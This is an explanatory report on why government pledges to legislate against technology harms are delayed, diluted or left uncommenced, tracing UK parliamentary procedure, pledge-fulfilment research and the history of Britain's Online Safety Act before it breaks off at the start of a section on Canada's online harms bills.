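# Why governments' promises to legislate on technology harms stall before they become law

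## What happens between a pledge and a binding law

Since the mid-2010s, ministers and legislators in many countries have promised laws against online abuse, the misuse of personal data, synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI generates or alters, including deepfakes of real people) and the dangers of the most capable AI models. A few of these laws passed within months. Others passed years late, lost important duties along the way, or never passed. Commentators tend to blame the difficulty of writing rules for a technology that keeps changing, the need to protect free speech and privacy, or lobbying by the companies concerned. Other possible causes are elections, changes of minister and a country's dependence on foreign firms. These causes act at different stages of lawmaking, so judging between them requires knowing the stages.

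### One invented bill, from promise to first fine

Suppose a British government wants to stop fraudsters from cloning people's voices. The bill and dates in this example are invented, but they follow real procedure, mostly as described in the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a handbook for the officials who prepare bills.

In March of year 1, a minister tells the House of Commons that the government will make every company offering voice-cloning software check that the owner of a voice has consented. The minister adds that companies that skip the check will be fined and their directors could go to prison. This is a pledge, meaning a public commitment by a government or a bill's sponsors to make a law on a stated harm. It may well contain no date. Under government guidance, ministers should not promise a bill for the coming session of Parliament until a cabinet committee,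 the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, has agreed to include it. Until then, the standard wording is that they intend to legislate "when parliamentary time allows".

The department then consults, publishing a green paper with options for discussion and later a white paper with firmer proposals. Banks, fraud charities, software firms and broadcasters reply, and many of the difficulties emerge at this stage. The department must decide whether an impressionist's recording counts as a clone, whether a patient who can no longer speak can consent through a relative, and who is the "provider" of free software that nobody owns. Settling these questions takes until the summer of year 2.

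The department then has to win a place for the bill in the government's programme. The cabinet committee usually receives about twice as many bids as it has slots, and it judges them on priority and readiness. Government bills get at most about a third of the time in the Commons chamber, often less. The voices bill is only half ready and its first bid fails, which delays it by a session. This shortage of slots and debating time can hold up a law even if neither lobbyists nor judges obstruct it.

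Drafting can begin only when the bill has a slot and ministers have collectively agreed its policy. Parliamentary Counsel, the government's drafting lawyers, write the text on instructions from the department. The department must consult the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, because the bill involves personal data. Officials should also take the bill to a digital regulation team in the technology ministry because it places a new burden on digital firms. The government may publish the bill in draft so that a parliamentary committee can examine it before the formal process starts, which catches mistakes but adds months.

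The government introduces the bill in November of year 3. The bill goes through five stages in the Commons and broadly the same five in the House of Lords: a first reading without debate, a second reading to debate the general principles, committee, report and third reading. In committee, members go through the text clause by clause, and in the Commons they usually hear from experts and interest groups first. At this stage the government keeps the fines but drops the prison terms for directors, after industry groups argue that nobody would take the job.

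In June of year 4 the two Houses agree a text and the bill becomes a statute, or is enacted, when it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. Newspapers prematurely report that the law now protects people's voices. A provision takes legal effect only at commencement. According to *Commencement*, a passage in Erskine May, the standard work on parliamentary procedure, an Act may take effect after a fixed period or on a date that a minister sets by regulations, and different provisions may have different dates. An Act with no commencement provision takes effect on Royal Assent. *Handling a bill in Parliament*, the UK government's guidance for drafters, sets a norm of at least two months between Royal Assent and commencement unless there is good reason to move faster.

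The voices Act lets the minister set the date because the duty depends on details that the Act does not contain. Ministers must still make regulations defining which companies the duty covers, and the regulator must write a code on what a proper consent check involves. Rules that ministers or regulators make under powers in a statute are called secondary legislation, and each set here needs its own consultation. The duty takes effect in October of year 5, and the regulator imposes its first fine in year 6.

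In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill and no cabinet committee chooses which bills go forward, so a pledge from a bill's sponsors often matters more than one from the government. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have to agree on it.

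### The clock and the kinds of stall

Parliament had the voices bill for seven months. The public waited four years and seven months from the minister's promise to the day the duty bound anyone. Both figures are correct, and a minister and a campaigner would each know which to quote. To make cases comparable, the clock here always starts at the first public commitment to legislate and stops when the duty binds. A speech deploring a harm does not start it, and neither does a consultation that leaves open whether to legislate at all. Royal Assent does not stop it. Where provisions commence on different dates, what counts is the duty that the pledge was about. A change of government does not reset the clock either, which is harsh on ministers who inherit a promise they never made, but the length of a wait and the blame for it are separate matters. (The interval for each case appears in "What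 the cases have in common and where they differ".)

The voices bill stalled in two ways. Delay is lost time at any stage, such as the session that passed after the failed bid. Dilution is the removal or narrowing of a duty, power or penalty between the pledge and the binding law, as happened to the directors' prison terms. The term is neutral, because a narrower duty is sometimes better and a pledge that a minister made in a hurry may deserve some trimming.

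A bill lapses when a parliamentary session, or the parliament itself, ends before the bill has passed. Britain allows a government to carry some bills over from one session to the next, but unfinished bills lapse at a general election, and their sponsors must begin again with a new bill. Withdrawal is a deliberate decision by the government, the sponsor or the European Commission to take a proposal back. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a government that has lost interest may let a bill run out of time. They can be distinguished only by looking at the surrounding record, such as what ministers said and which bills they scheduled first.

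The last kind of stall, in which a law is passed but not brought into force, is the easiest to miss. Section 15 of Britain's Care Act 2014 provides for a lifetime cap on what a person pays for social care. Successive governments delayed, redesigned and then abandoned the cap, according to the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026), but the section is still on the statute book and a minister could still bring it into force. The society, which studies Parliament, also cites a House of Lords Library estimate that 480 Acts from 1960 to 2020 contain at least one provision that ministers have never brought fully into force. The estimate includes Acts in which only a minor provision is dormant, so it does not measure broken promises, but it does show that the practice is common. Even after a minister signs an order setting a start date, the date can change. In June 2026 a minister signed an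 order to start new prisoner-release rules that September, and in July the government announced that it intended to pause them.

In a 1995 case brought by the Fire Brigades Union, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that ministers may not lawfully decide never to bring a provision into force and must keep the question under review. But judges cannot bring it into force or make a minister do so. In New Zealand, the drafting guidance *Some specific types of empowering provisions* recommends that an Act which leaves its starting date to the government should generally also contain a backstop date, so that a government which no longer supports the Act cannot thwart the will of Parliament.

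### Checking a law against protected rights

Technology laws conflict with protected rights more often than most other laws do. Rules on harmful posts restrict speech, and rules on detecting abuse can require companies to scan private messages. Rights compatibility review is any check of a proposed or enacted law against these rights by ministers, parliamentary committees or courts. Countries differ most in when they carry it out.

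In Britain, the legal checks begin before anyone outside government has seen the bill. The department's lawyers write a memorandum on the legal risks, including whether the bill is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects private life and free expression, among other things. They must send it to the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers, at least three weeks before the papers go to the cabinet committee. Section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998, which the Home Office (1998) brought into force that November, then requires the minister in charge to make a public statement before second reading in each House. The minister must state either that they consider the bill compatible with Convention rights, or that they cannot say so but the government wishes to proceed anyway. According to the guide, ministers most often need the second form when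 one House has added an amendment that the government opposes and considers incompatible.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, then examines the department's reasons for interfering with a right, asks for further memoranda if it finds them inadequate, and reports on bills it has concerns about. Its members often move amendments to implement its recommendations. After a bill becomes law, courts can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

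So Parliament is the only body in this chain that can veto a British bill, and a minister who blames human rights law for a missing duty has chosen to leave that duty out. It is hard to establish how often ministers make that choice, because the memorandum is confidential and officials may not normally reveal even that they asked the Law Officers for advice. When lawyers talk a minister out of a clause, there is no public trace of it, so the British record probably understates the effect of rights review.

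Canada requires more documentation. The Minister of Justice must table a Charter Statement for every government bill, which identifies the rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that the bill may affect and what might justify the effect. The statement is an explanation for Parliament and the public, not a legal ruling. Courts can strike the law down later, subject to a Charter clause that permits reasonable limits on rights.

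The European Union checks proposed laws against its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission assesses its own proposals, the EU's data protection supervisor gives an opinion on those that touch personal data, and the lawyers of the Parliament and the Council advise during negotiations. The Court of Justice can still annul a law after it passes. In 2014 it declared invalid a 2006 directive that had required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications.

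In the United States, rights review comes mostly after enactment. Congress has no equivalent of the section 19 statement. Its members and their lawyers argue about the constitution while they draft, but the decisive test is a lawsuit. Companies or civil liberties groups challenge laws under the First Amendment, which bars laws that abridge the freedom of speech. They often sue before a law takes effect, and a judge can suspend it while the case runs. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the parts of the Communications Decency Act, passed the year before, that restricted indecent material online to protect children. A law blocked in this way leaves a published opinion explaining why, but a clause dropped inside a British ministry leaves no such record, so anyone comparing the two countries will tend to notice rights review in America and miss it in Britain.

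### How often parties keep their promises

The best evidence on how many promises stall concerns election manifestos, and it suggests that politicians keep more of their promises than most voters think. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries: the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine in Western Europe.

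Researchers first read each manifesto and pick out every statement that commits the party to a specific, checkable action or outcome. A statement with soft wording such as "we support" counts as a pledge if the commitment is unequivocal. A vow that the government will show respect for families does not, because no evidence could settle whether it was kept. The researchers then search statutes, decrees, budgets and other records, and class each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. A party that promised to cut a tax from 25 to 20 percent and reached 23 has partly fulfilled its pledge. Judging fulfillment is more reliable than identifying pledges. Thomson and colleagues had nine researchers pick out the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, and pairs of them agreed on 74 percent of the statements on average. When seven researchers judged whether 40 sample pledges had been fulfilled,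 pairs agreed 93 percent of the time.

Governing parties at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80 percent. The highest rates came from Canada, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where one party usually governs alone. Rates were lower in Austria, Bulgaria, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, where coalitions are normal. American presidents' parties at least partly fulfilled over 60 percent. *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a later book from the same project by Naurin, Royed and Thomson, similarly concludes that in most countries, most of the time, governments act on a majority of their pledges.

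A party that governs alone is much better placed to keep its pledges because it holds every ministry and doesn't have to trade promises away to a coalition partner in return for office. Voters also know whom to blame. The advantage does not seem to depend on having a majority in parliament, since Thomson and colleagues found the highest rates of pledge fulfilment among single-party governments both with and without one. This suggests that sharing executive power is a bigger obstacle than lacking votes in parliament. Within coalitions, a pledge is most likely to be fulfilled when the party that made it holds the post of prime minister, or when another governing party made a similar pledge.

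The rate also depends on whether the promise was made before or after coalition bargaining. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, counted 188 promises in the agreement that Germany's three governing parties signed in 2013 and found that the government fully kept 64 percent of them and partly kept another 15 percent. A high rate is to be expected, because promises in such agreements have already survived bargaining between the partners. For Austria, Praprotnik, who tracks election promises there, gives an average of 55 percent for governing parties' manifesto pledges. She writes that promises are more likely to be kept when they preserve the status quo, the matter lies wholly within national control, the economy grows, and the government serves its full term. A new law on a global technology changes the status quo by definition and, in an EU member state, often concerns matters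 that are not wholly within national control.

### Exposure to the world economy

Schneider and Thomson (2023), in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, later used the same data to study national control. They tested whether parties that went on to govern kept fewer of their 7,770 pledges where the national economy was more open. They measured openness with an established index that combines trade and investment flows with the rules that govern them. In their sample, the index ranges from 40, in the fairly closed United States of the 1970s and 1980s, to 91, in countries such as Ireland around 2000.

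Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, found that economic openness makes governing parties less likely to keep their promises. In a version of the analysis that compares whole manifestos, each standard deviation of extra openness lowers the odds that a governing party keeps a promise by 38 percent. The predicted chance of at least partial fulfilment drops from 81 percent in very closed economies to 50 percent in rather open ones. Parties in open economies do not respond by promising less.

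Schneider and Thomson propose three ways in which economic openness makes promises harder to keep. Open economies are more exposed to shocks that make a promise unaffordable or unwise by the time the party is in office. Trade and investment treaties restrict what a government may do, sometimes in ways the party did not notice when it wrote its manifesto. Firms that profit from openness also lobby against promises that threaten them, and their ability to move elsewhere gives them more influence. Their example is the British Conservatives' 2010 promise to cut net migration below 100,000 a year, which EU free movement rules, employers' demand for workers and an unpredictable economy all made harder to keep.

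The average effect is better supported than the mechanisms. Actual flows of trade and money predicted broken promises more strongly than treaties and rules did, which fits the lobbying explanation, but a direct measure of economic uncertainty showed no effect. The other evidence for the mechanisms comes mainly from one British promise that failed. The effect is also weaker for right-wing parties, whose promises conflict less often with business interests. Under the theory, promises to place duties on multinational technology companies seem likely to be broken more often, whichever party makes them. This is an inference, because an index of trade and investment does not measure how much a country depends on a few foreign platforms.

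### What the averages leave out

None of these studies reports a separate rate for technology laws, and their data run only from the 1970s to the 2010s. They also cover manifestos, while many pledges on technology come from ministers between elections, from the sponsors of bills in Congress or from the European Commission. The method also hides most of the stalls described above. Researchers judge a pledge within the life of the government that took office after the election, so a law passed seven years later under another prime minister counts against the party that first promised it, as if it had never passed. The main analyses put partly and fully kept promises together, so their results don't show which pledges were diluted. A manifesto promise only to pass an Act could count as kept even if no minister ever brought the Act into force.

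British parties governing alone at least partly kept 86 percent of their promises in this data, so someone who knows nothing else about a British pledge should expect it to be kept at least in part. This makes it less plausible that technology laws stall for a reason that would apply equally well to every other kind of law, such as "politicians do not mean what they say".

Lists of stalled technology laws are misleading because a long fight produces hearings, leaked drafts, campaigns and newspaper investigations, while a dull bill that passes in eight months gets almost no attention. If governments made 100 technology pledges, kept 80 and stalled on 20, a writer who picked seven well-known stalls and two successes would have a list on which 78 percent of pledges stalled, when the true share was 20 percent. Such lists also omit pledges that governments dropped so quietly that nobody remembers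 them, which makes stalling look less common than it is. Nobody has counted all the technology pledges, so the true share is unknown.

Studying only notorious failures also distorts conclusions about causes. If companies lobbied against all seven of the notorious bills, that would be strong evidence that lobbying mattered only if they had left most successful bills alone. Researchers can still learn from each failure who proposed a cut, at what stage, what reason they gave at the time, and whether the delay began before or after the supposed cause appeared. A few laws that passed quickly provide a comparison, though the sample is small and someone still has to choose it.

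## The United Kingdom's online safety law, 2017 to 2025

In 2015 the Conservatives promised to keep children off pornography websites, and in 2018 a Conservative government promised to make social media companies responsible for their users' safety. Parliament passed a law on pornography in 2017, but ministers never brought its central duty into force. Instead, they pursued its aim through the 2018 promise, which became the Online Safety Act in October 2023 and began to bind companies in March 2025. Ministers removed the bill's most disputed duty, kept a disputed power over private messages, and left several of the hardest questions to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has not yet settled all of them.

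### Age checks for pornography

The 2015 manifesto promise became Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017. *The demise of the UK's current age verification plans for online porn* (O'Dell, 2019) explains that section 14 required pornography websites to keep out anyone under 18, and section 16 let the government appoint a regulator to enforce this. As a last resort, internet providers would have had to block sites that refused to comply.

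The Act received Royal Assent in April 2017. That summer Matt Hancock, the digital minister, signed an order to begin bringing it into force, and the government's announcement, *A better deal for consumers in the digital age*, gave April 2018 as the expected date for age checks. That left about nine months to appoint a regulator, write guidance, consult on it and get it through Parliament. The government did not appoint the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, until February 2018. According to the BBFC's *Age-verification for online pornography to begin in July*, the guidance went before Parliament that October, and Parliament approved it in December. Ministers then set a new start date of 15 July 2019. The first date would have slipped even without obstruction from opponents, because the department's own procedure took longer than its timetable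 allowed.

Less than four weeks before the new date, Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State responsible for digital policy, told the Commons that the age-check scheme would be delayed again (Parallel Parliament, 2019). His department had not sent the European Commission the guidance that set the standard for an acceptable age check, though it had sent the rest of the scheme where necessary. Britain was still in the European Union, and an EU directive required member states to send the Commission drafts of new technical rules, including rules for online services, before adopting them. This gave the Commission and the other member states time to object to a rule that would shut out foreign firms. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 1996 that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that a government had failed to send, so a website could have escaped a penalty by pointing to the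 omission.

Wright learned of the mistake on Friday 14 June. Computer Weekly counted the resulting delay as the third. He told MPs it would last about six months. Notification would start a three-month standstill, which the Commission could extend by a month if it wanted a closer look, and Parliament would then have about 40 days to object to the guidance. John Whittingdale, who had once held Wright's job, said the department had made this kind of mistake before. Wright said he was making "an apology for delay, not a change of policy".

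Privacy campaigners had already been asking for a delay. An age check for pornography can connect a person's identity to their sexual interests. In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and showed how such a leak can harm people. Open Rights Group's *Analysis of BBFC Age Verification Certificate Standard June 2019* (2019) found that the BBFC's privacy standard was voluntary, that companies wrote their own security rules and the BBFC only checked that they followed them, and that the BBFC could not fine a company that broke them. Companies had 80 days between the standard's publication and the July start date. One of them, MindGeek, expected 20 to 25 million British adults to sign up for its service, AgeID, in the first month. MindGeek was also the dominant online pornography company, and Open Rights Group's *The government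 is acting negligently on privacy and porn AV* objected that its ownership of AgeID, the likely market leader in age checks, created a conflict of interest.

These objections were to how the government had designed the scheme, and a compulsory standard would have resolved most of them. Wright replied that data protection law already applied to every company involved, and that he saw no conflict between protecting adults' privacy and protecting children.

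Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, and Nicky Morgan replaced Wright. On 16 October, Morgan announced that the government would not commence Part 3 and would pursue its aims through its planned wider law on online harms (Morgan, *2019 Statement on Online Harms*, 2019). The next day, her junior minister, Matt Warman, defended the decision in the Commons, arguing that one coherent law would protect children better (Parallel Parliament, *Online Pornography*, 2019). The 2017 Act did not cover social media, where one MP said more than half a million pornographic images were posted each day. The government had spent about £2.2 million on the scheme.

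The gap that Warman described was real, but Margot James, his predecessor, told him that MPs had already discussed the exemption for Twitter and agreed to review it a year after the checks began. Damian Collins, a Conservative who chaired the committee that scrutinised the department, saw no reason why the government could not start the checks and add the wider law later. James also said that children's charities, age-check firms and the pornography industry were all ready, and BBFC (2019) stated that it had all its systems in place.

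That makes industry lobbying an unlikely cause of the October decision. Drafting problems are also a weak explanation, since the text was finished. James said the government had dealt with the privacy issues, and the notification period would have ended around the turn of the year. But the people in charge had changed. When Collins asked what had happened since the summer, Warman answered only that he and Morgan believed the wider law would achieve more. Helen Goodman, a Labour MP, predicted that children would wait another two or three years. The duty to check ages took effect in July 2025, five years and nine months after the October decision.

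### From green paper to bill

The wider law began with a green paper on internet safety in October 2017, which mostly proposed voluntary measures such as a code of practice and a levy on social media firms. It did not commit the government to legislate. Hancock made that commitment in May 2018, so this section measures the delay from then. The *Online Harms* White Paper of April 2019 set out the central idea, a statutory duty of care that would require services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to their users, with an independent regulator to enforce it.

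Warman told MPs in October 2019 that a draft would be ready for scrutiny in the new year. After an election that December and the start of the pandemic, the government published its full response to the White Paper consultation in December 2020 and a draft bill in May 2021. A joint committee of both Houses examined the draft, and the government introduced the bill in March 2022. Parliament therefore had no bill to vote on for nearly four of the five and a half years between Hancock's commitment and Royal Assent.

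The law's broad scope explains some of the delay. The government estimated that it would cover 20,000 to 25,000 businesses, about four-fifths of them small. The law had to suit services as different as Facebook, a search engine and a parish noticeboard, and every exemption risked letting a dangerous site through. Bernard (2023) notes in *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* that the text more than doubled in length after the first draft, to around 300 pages, and that turmoil in the government's leadership delayed the bill several times.

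### Content that is lawful but harmful to adults

For illegal posts, the drafters could rely on offences that Parliament had already defined. They also had more freedom to protect children, since the state may keep lawful material from them. Material that adults may lawfully publish and read, such as praise of extreme dieting or false medical advice, was harder to regulate. The drafters had to define harm without an offence to refer to, and then decide what a company should do about speech that the state did not forbid.

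| Text | What counted as harmful to adults | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper, April 2019 | A list of examples with "less clear" definitions, including trolling, disinformation and violent content | Meet a general duty of care |
| Draft bill, May 2021 | Kinds that ministers would list later, plus content likely to have a significant effect on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities" | The largest services: assess the risk and state in their terms how they would deal with it |
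| Bill, March 2022 | Kinds that ministers would list later, plus kinds that risked significant harm to "an appreciable number of adults" | The largest services: assess the risk, state in their terms how they would treat the listed kinds, and report other kinds to Ofcom |
| Act, October 2023 | No general definition. The Act names content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse or hatred aimed at characteristics such as race, religion or sex | The largest services: offer adults tools to see less of it |

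The White Paper gave examples of harmful content but no test for identifying it. The 2021 draft bill included a test, but it required companies to predict how a post would affect an imaginary person. The 2022 bill replaced that person with an unspecified number of people. Both bills also left the main list of harmful content to secondary legislation, so MPs had to debate the duty without knowing which content it covered. Ministers did not publish an indicative list until July 2022. It included abuse and harassment, the promotion of self-harm and eating disorders, and demonstrably false health claims.

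Neither bill required companies to remove lawful posts. Ministers could fairly say that the duty was about openness, because platforms already deleted lawful material under their own rules, often inconsistently, and would now have to explain those rules. Critics replied that companies facing fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue would delete anything doubtful, and that a future minister could add unwelcome opinions to the list. No version of the definition could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what companies would do under pressure.

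Parliamentary committees objected to the duty early, on free-expression grounds. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opposed it in July 2021. That December the joint committee on the draft bill, which Collins chaired, recommended replacing it with a duty to run systems that reduce foreseeable risks. This scrutiny was one form of the rights compatibility review described in "What happens between a pledge and a binding law". The government kept the duty anyway.

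The bill was close to leaving the Commons in July 2022 when Johnson announced his resignation and the government postponed the remaining debate. Kemi Badenoch, a candidate to succeed him, complained that it amounted to "legislating for hurt feelings". David Davis, a Conservative MP, and the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Open Rights Group also wanted to remove the bill's duty on legal but harmful posts. Liz Truss, the next prime minister, told MPs in September that she wanted to protect children while allowing free speech. On 28 November, Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State under Rishi Sunak, announced that the government would remove the duty. She argued that it gave companies a motive to delete legitimate posts and gave future governments influence over lawful speech.

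Labour called the change a serious weakening of the bill. The Samaritans, a charity that works to prevent suicide, objected that harmful material remains dangerous to people after they turn 18. In a debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, Labour's Alex Davies-Jones attributed the problem to the decision to regulate content instead of the algorithms that spread it. A year earlier, the joint committee had recommended an approach similar to hers.

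The drafting problem was real, but Johnson's government had been willing to legislate despite it. The free-expression argument changed little between July 2021 and November 2022, so it alone does not explain the timing. The government accepted it once new ministers who agreed with it took office. Removing the provisions took little time. MPs sent the affected clauses back to a committee in December 2022, and the bill left the Commons on 17 January 2023.

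Donelan described what remained as a "triple shield". Companies must remove illegal content, they must enforce their own terms and not delete posts arbitrarily, and the largest must give adults tools to control what they see. Nicky Morgan, by then a member of the House of Lords, wanted those tools on by default, with the option to turn them off, and Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) records the Bishop of Oxford's speech in support. The government agreed only that services must ask adults to choose at the earliest opportunity. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, the tools include content filters, warnings and controls on contact with unverified users, but the duty to provide them will not apply until Ofcom finishes its code, by mid-2027 at the latest. Until then, adults in Britain have no legal right to the tools that replaced the duty ministers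 removed in 2022.

### The power over encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. Social media companies already check openly posted images against databases of digital signatures of known child abuse images. To do the same on an encrypted service, software would have to check each picture on the phone, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

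The bill's text on this, now section 121 of the Act, does not mention encryption. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom may order a service to find and take down terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content using accredited technology, meaning tools that meet minimum accuracy standards approved by ministers. Alternatively, it may order the service to use its best endeavours to develop or source a tool for child abuse content. Orders about terrorism can cover only public posts, but orders about child abuse can also cover private messages.

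WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave Britain if the law required them to weaken their encryption (UKTN, 2023). They objected that nobody could scan messages for one purpose without creating a weakness that others could exploit. Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, made the same argument in the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *All 17 Lord Moylan contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*). He proposed an amendment to forbid any order that would weaken or remove end-to-end encryption. Two charities that work against child abuse, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, lobbied against the amendment, so the pressure came from charities as well as companies.

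Lord Parkinson, the minister, agreed that encryption should not be weakened but refused to write that into the bill because he thought naming a technology would soon make the law out of date. Moylan did not press for a vote he was sure to lose. Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat, thought most orders would be routine, because they would go to firms that were slow to adopt standard tools or that wanted an order as legal cover. He foresaw real trouble only where a company sincerely believed the tool would endanger its users. The government did add a safeguard requiring Ofcom to commission a report from a "skilled person" before issuing an order, as Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* describes. Civil society groups considered the safeguard inadequate.

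On 6 September 2023, at the bill's last stage in the Lords, Parkinson said that Ofcom could issue an order only "where technically feasible", according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*. Many people took this as a retreat. When Moylan asked him to point to those words in the clause, Parkinson could not, and answered that Ofcom would be unable to require a tool if none met the standards on accuracy and privacy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023). The next day Donelan said that companies might have to develop scanning technology as a last resort, as TechCentral's *UK refuses to back down on anti-encryption stance* (2023) reported.

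The government denied a U-turn, and the wording of the Act supports the denial. The firms' threats won them an assurance in debate, but not the wording they wanted. Andy Yen, head of the encrypted email company Proton, told Business Standard (2023) that a future government need only change its mind. British courts generally consult a minister's words in Parliament only when a statute is ambiguous or obscure, and section 121 is probably neither. The drafters could have written feasibility into section 121, as they did elsewhere in the Act. When Ofcom prepares its codes of practice, it must have regard to the principle that the measures be technically feasible, and a code may not recommend scanning private messages at all. For orders under section 121, Ofcom has promised in its guidance to consider feasibility, but it notes that the Act does not require this, and it can rewrite the guidance.

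Ofcom cannot use the power yet. It sent its advice on minimum standards to the Secretary of State in May 2026. The Secretary of State must approve and publish the standards, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must then accredit a tool that meets them. After that, Ofcom would have to commission the skilled person's report, warn the company, hear its reply, and weigh privacy, free expression and less intrusive alternatives before ordering it to use the tool. WhatsApp stayed in Britain, and the 2023 dispute between its owners and the government remains unresolved.

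### What the long scrutiny improved

The Online Safety Act makes Warman's 2019 argument look stronger. The 2017 scheme applied to commercial pornography websites. The Act also covers social media that allow pornography, and peers made its standard for age checks stricter. *The Online Safety Bill* (2023), an account of the Lords stages by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an amendment requiring the checks to be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child.

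Other improvements came from outside the original draft. The government extended the bill to cover paid scam advertisements, which the 2021 text had left out, after the joint committee and others pressed for it. Members of the Lords wanted companies to consider how a service's design, such as letting adults search for and contact other users, puts children at risk. Wiggin's *UK House of Commons responds to House of Lords amendments* explains that the Commons answered with compromise wording. An amendment published by the UK Parliament requires the largest services to have a policy on giving parents information about a child who has died, a change bereaved families had campaigned for. Another gave Ofcom 18 months to draft its first main codes, with a single extension if it explained why. Moylan thought the finished bill threatened free speech but praised the debates as the Lords "at its deliberative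 best".

He also complained that cooperation had barely extended to members concerned about privacy, and the encryption debate supports him. The benefits of scrutiny can justify only the time spent on it. The joint committee, the Commons committees and the Lords took roughly a year and a half in total. Much of the remaining time went on preparing a draft and waiting for Conservative leadership contests to end. The improvements to age checks do not justify leaving the 2017 scheme dormant either, because ministers could have started it and strengthened it later, as Collins had suggested.

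### Ofcom's codes and the register of large services

Most of the Act's duties could not take effect until Ofcom had written codes and guidance. A company that follows the codes is treated as complying with the relevant duties, and one that uses other measures must record how they achieve the same result. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July. Ofcom (2023) reported, in a plan last updated in July 2026, that it had opened investigations into nearly 100 services.

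Some of these concern the age checks that Parliament first required in 2017. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for having no adequate checks. The same month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, formerly MindGeek, over Pornhub. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, Pornhub relies on signals from Apple about a user's age, and Ofcom doubts that Aylo examined the method carefully enough before adopting it.

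Ofcom is also still adding to the codes. Since 30 September 2026 they have recommended that higher-risk services detect known intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. (The separate law on making such images is covered in "Britain's offence of creating sexual deepfakes".) In November Ofcom announced tougher measures on child abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). According to Reed Smith's log, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the duties began, and called this "concerning". Nine months is a short trial, but the finding suggests that people do not become safer as soon as a duty takes effect.

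The longest delay since Royal Assent concerns the register of the largest services, which have extra duties. Category 1 services, the most heavily regulated group, must offer the tools for adults and a way for users to verify their identity, among other things. Parliament left the thresholds to secondary legislation. Peers led by Morgan won a change in 2023 that allowed a small but dangerous site to enter Category 1 because of its features alone, but the regulations ministers made in 2025, on Ofcom's advice, did not use that option. Under the thresholds in Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, every Category 1 service must have more than 7 million monthly UK users. A small forum that encourages suicide must still deal with illegal content and protect children, but it has none of the extra duties.

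The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged those regulations in court. It feared that the identity rules would let a verified vandal shut out the pseudonymous volunteers who correct Wikipedia's errors. In April 2023 Moylan had already proposed exempting services like Wikipedia, and Allan had asked whether anyone in the Lords really wanted Ofcom to supervise it. Parkinson replied that an exemption for services "working to benefit the public" would be too hard to define. According to Moylan, the minister later said he thought Wikipedia would not be in scope, but that the decision was Ofcom's.

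The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but warned ministers and Ofcom that they did not have a free hand to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. Ofcom had planned to publish the register that summer. It attributed the delay to the case and announced that companies could comment on its provisional decisions in early 2026 (*Update on online safety implementation plans*, 2025). Liz Kendall, by then the Secretary of State responsible for the Act under a Labour government, pressed Ofcom over the delay in *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2025). The lawsuit explains why Ofcom missed the original date, but the register took another eleven months after the judgment. Slaughter and May find the delays unsurprising because Parliament left Ofcom to settle so many of the most contested questions.

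Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026, with eleven services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, WhatsApp and X. Wikipedia is instead on a watch list of services close to the thresholds. The list carries no extra duties, but PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026) notes that Ofcom could move Wikipedia into Category 1 later. Consultation on most of the extra duties closed in October, and Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027.

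Ministers have meanwhile pledged to ban social media companies from offering their services to children under 16. Kendall announced the ban in June 2026 (*June progress statement*, 2026), and the government plans to publish the first regulations before the end of the year.

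## Canada's three online harms bills

Canada has spent longer working on a similar law than Britain did, and it has not yet passed one. The governing Liberals promised in their 2019 election platform to make social media companies remove illegal content, including hate speech, within 24 hours or face significant penalties. They have since won three elections and introduced three bills. Bill C-36 lapsed at the 2021 election, Bill C-63 lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Bill C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee in December 2026.

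### Separate plans for users and platforms

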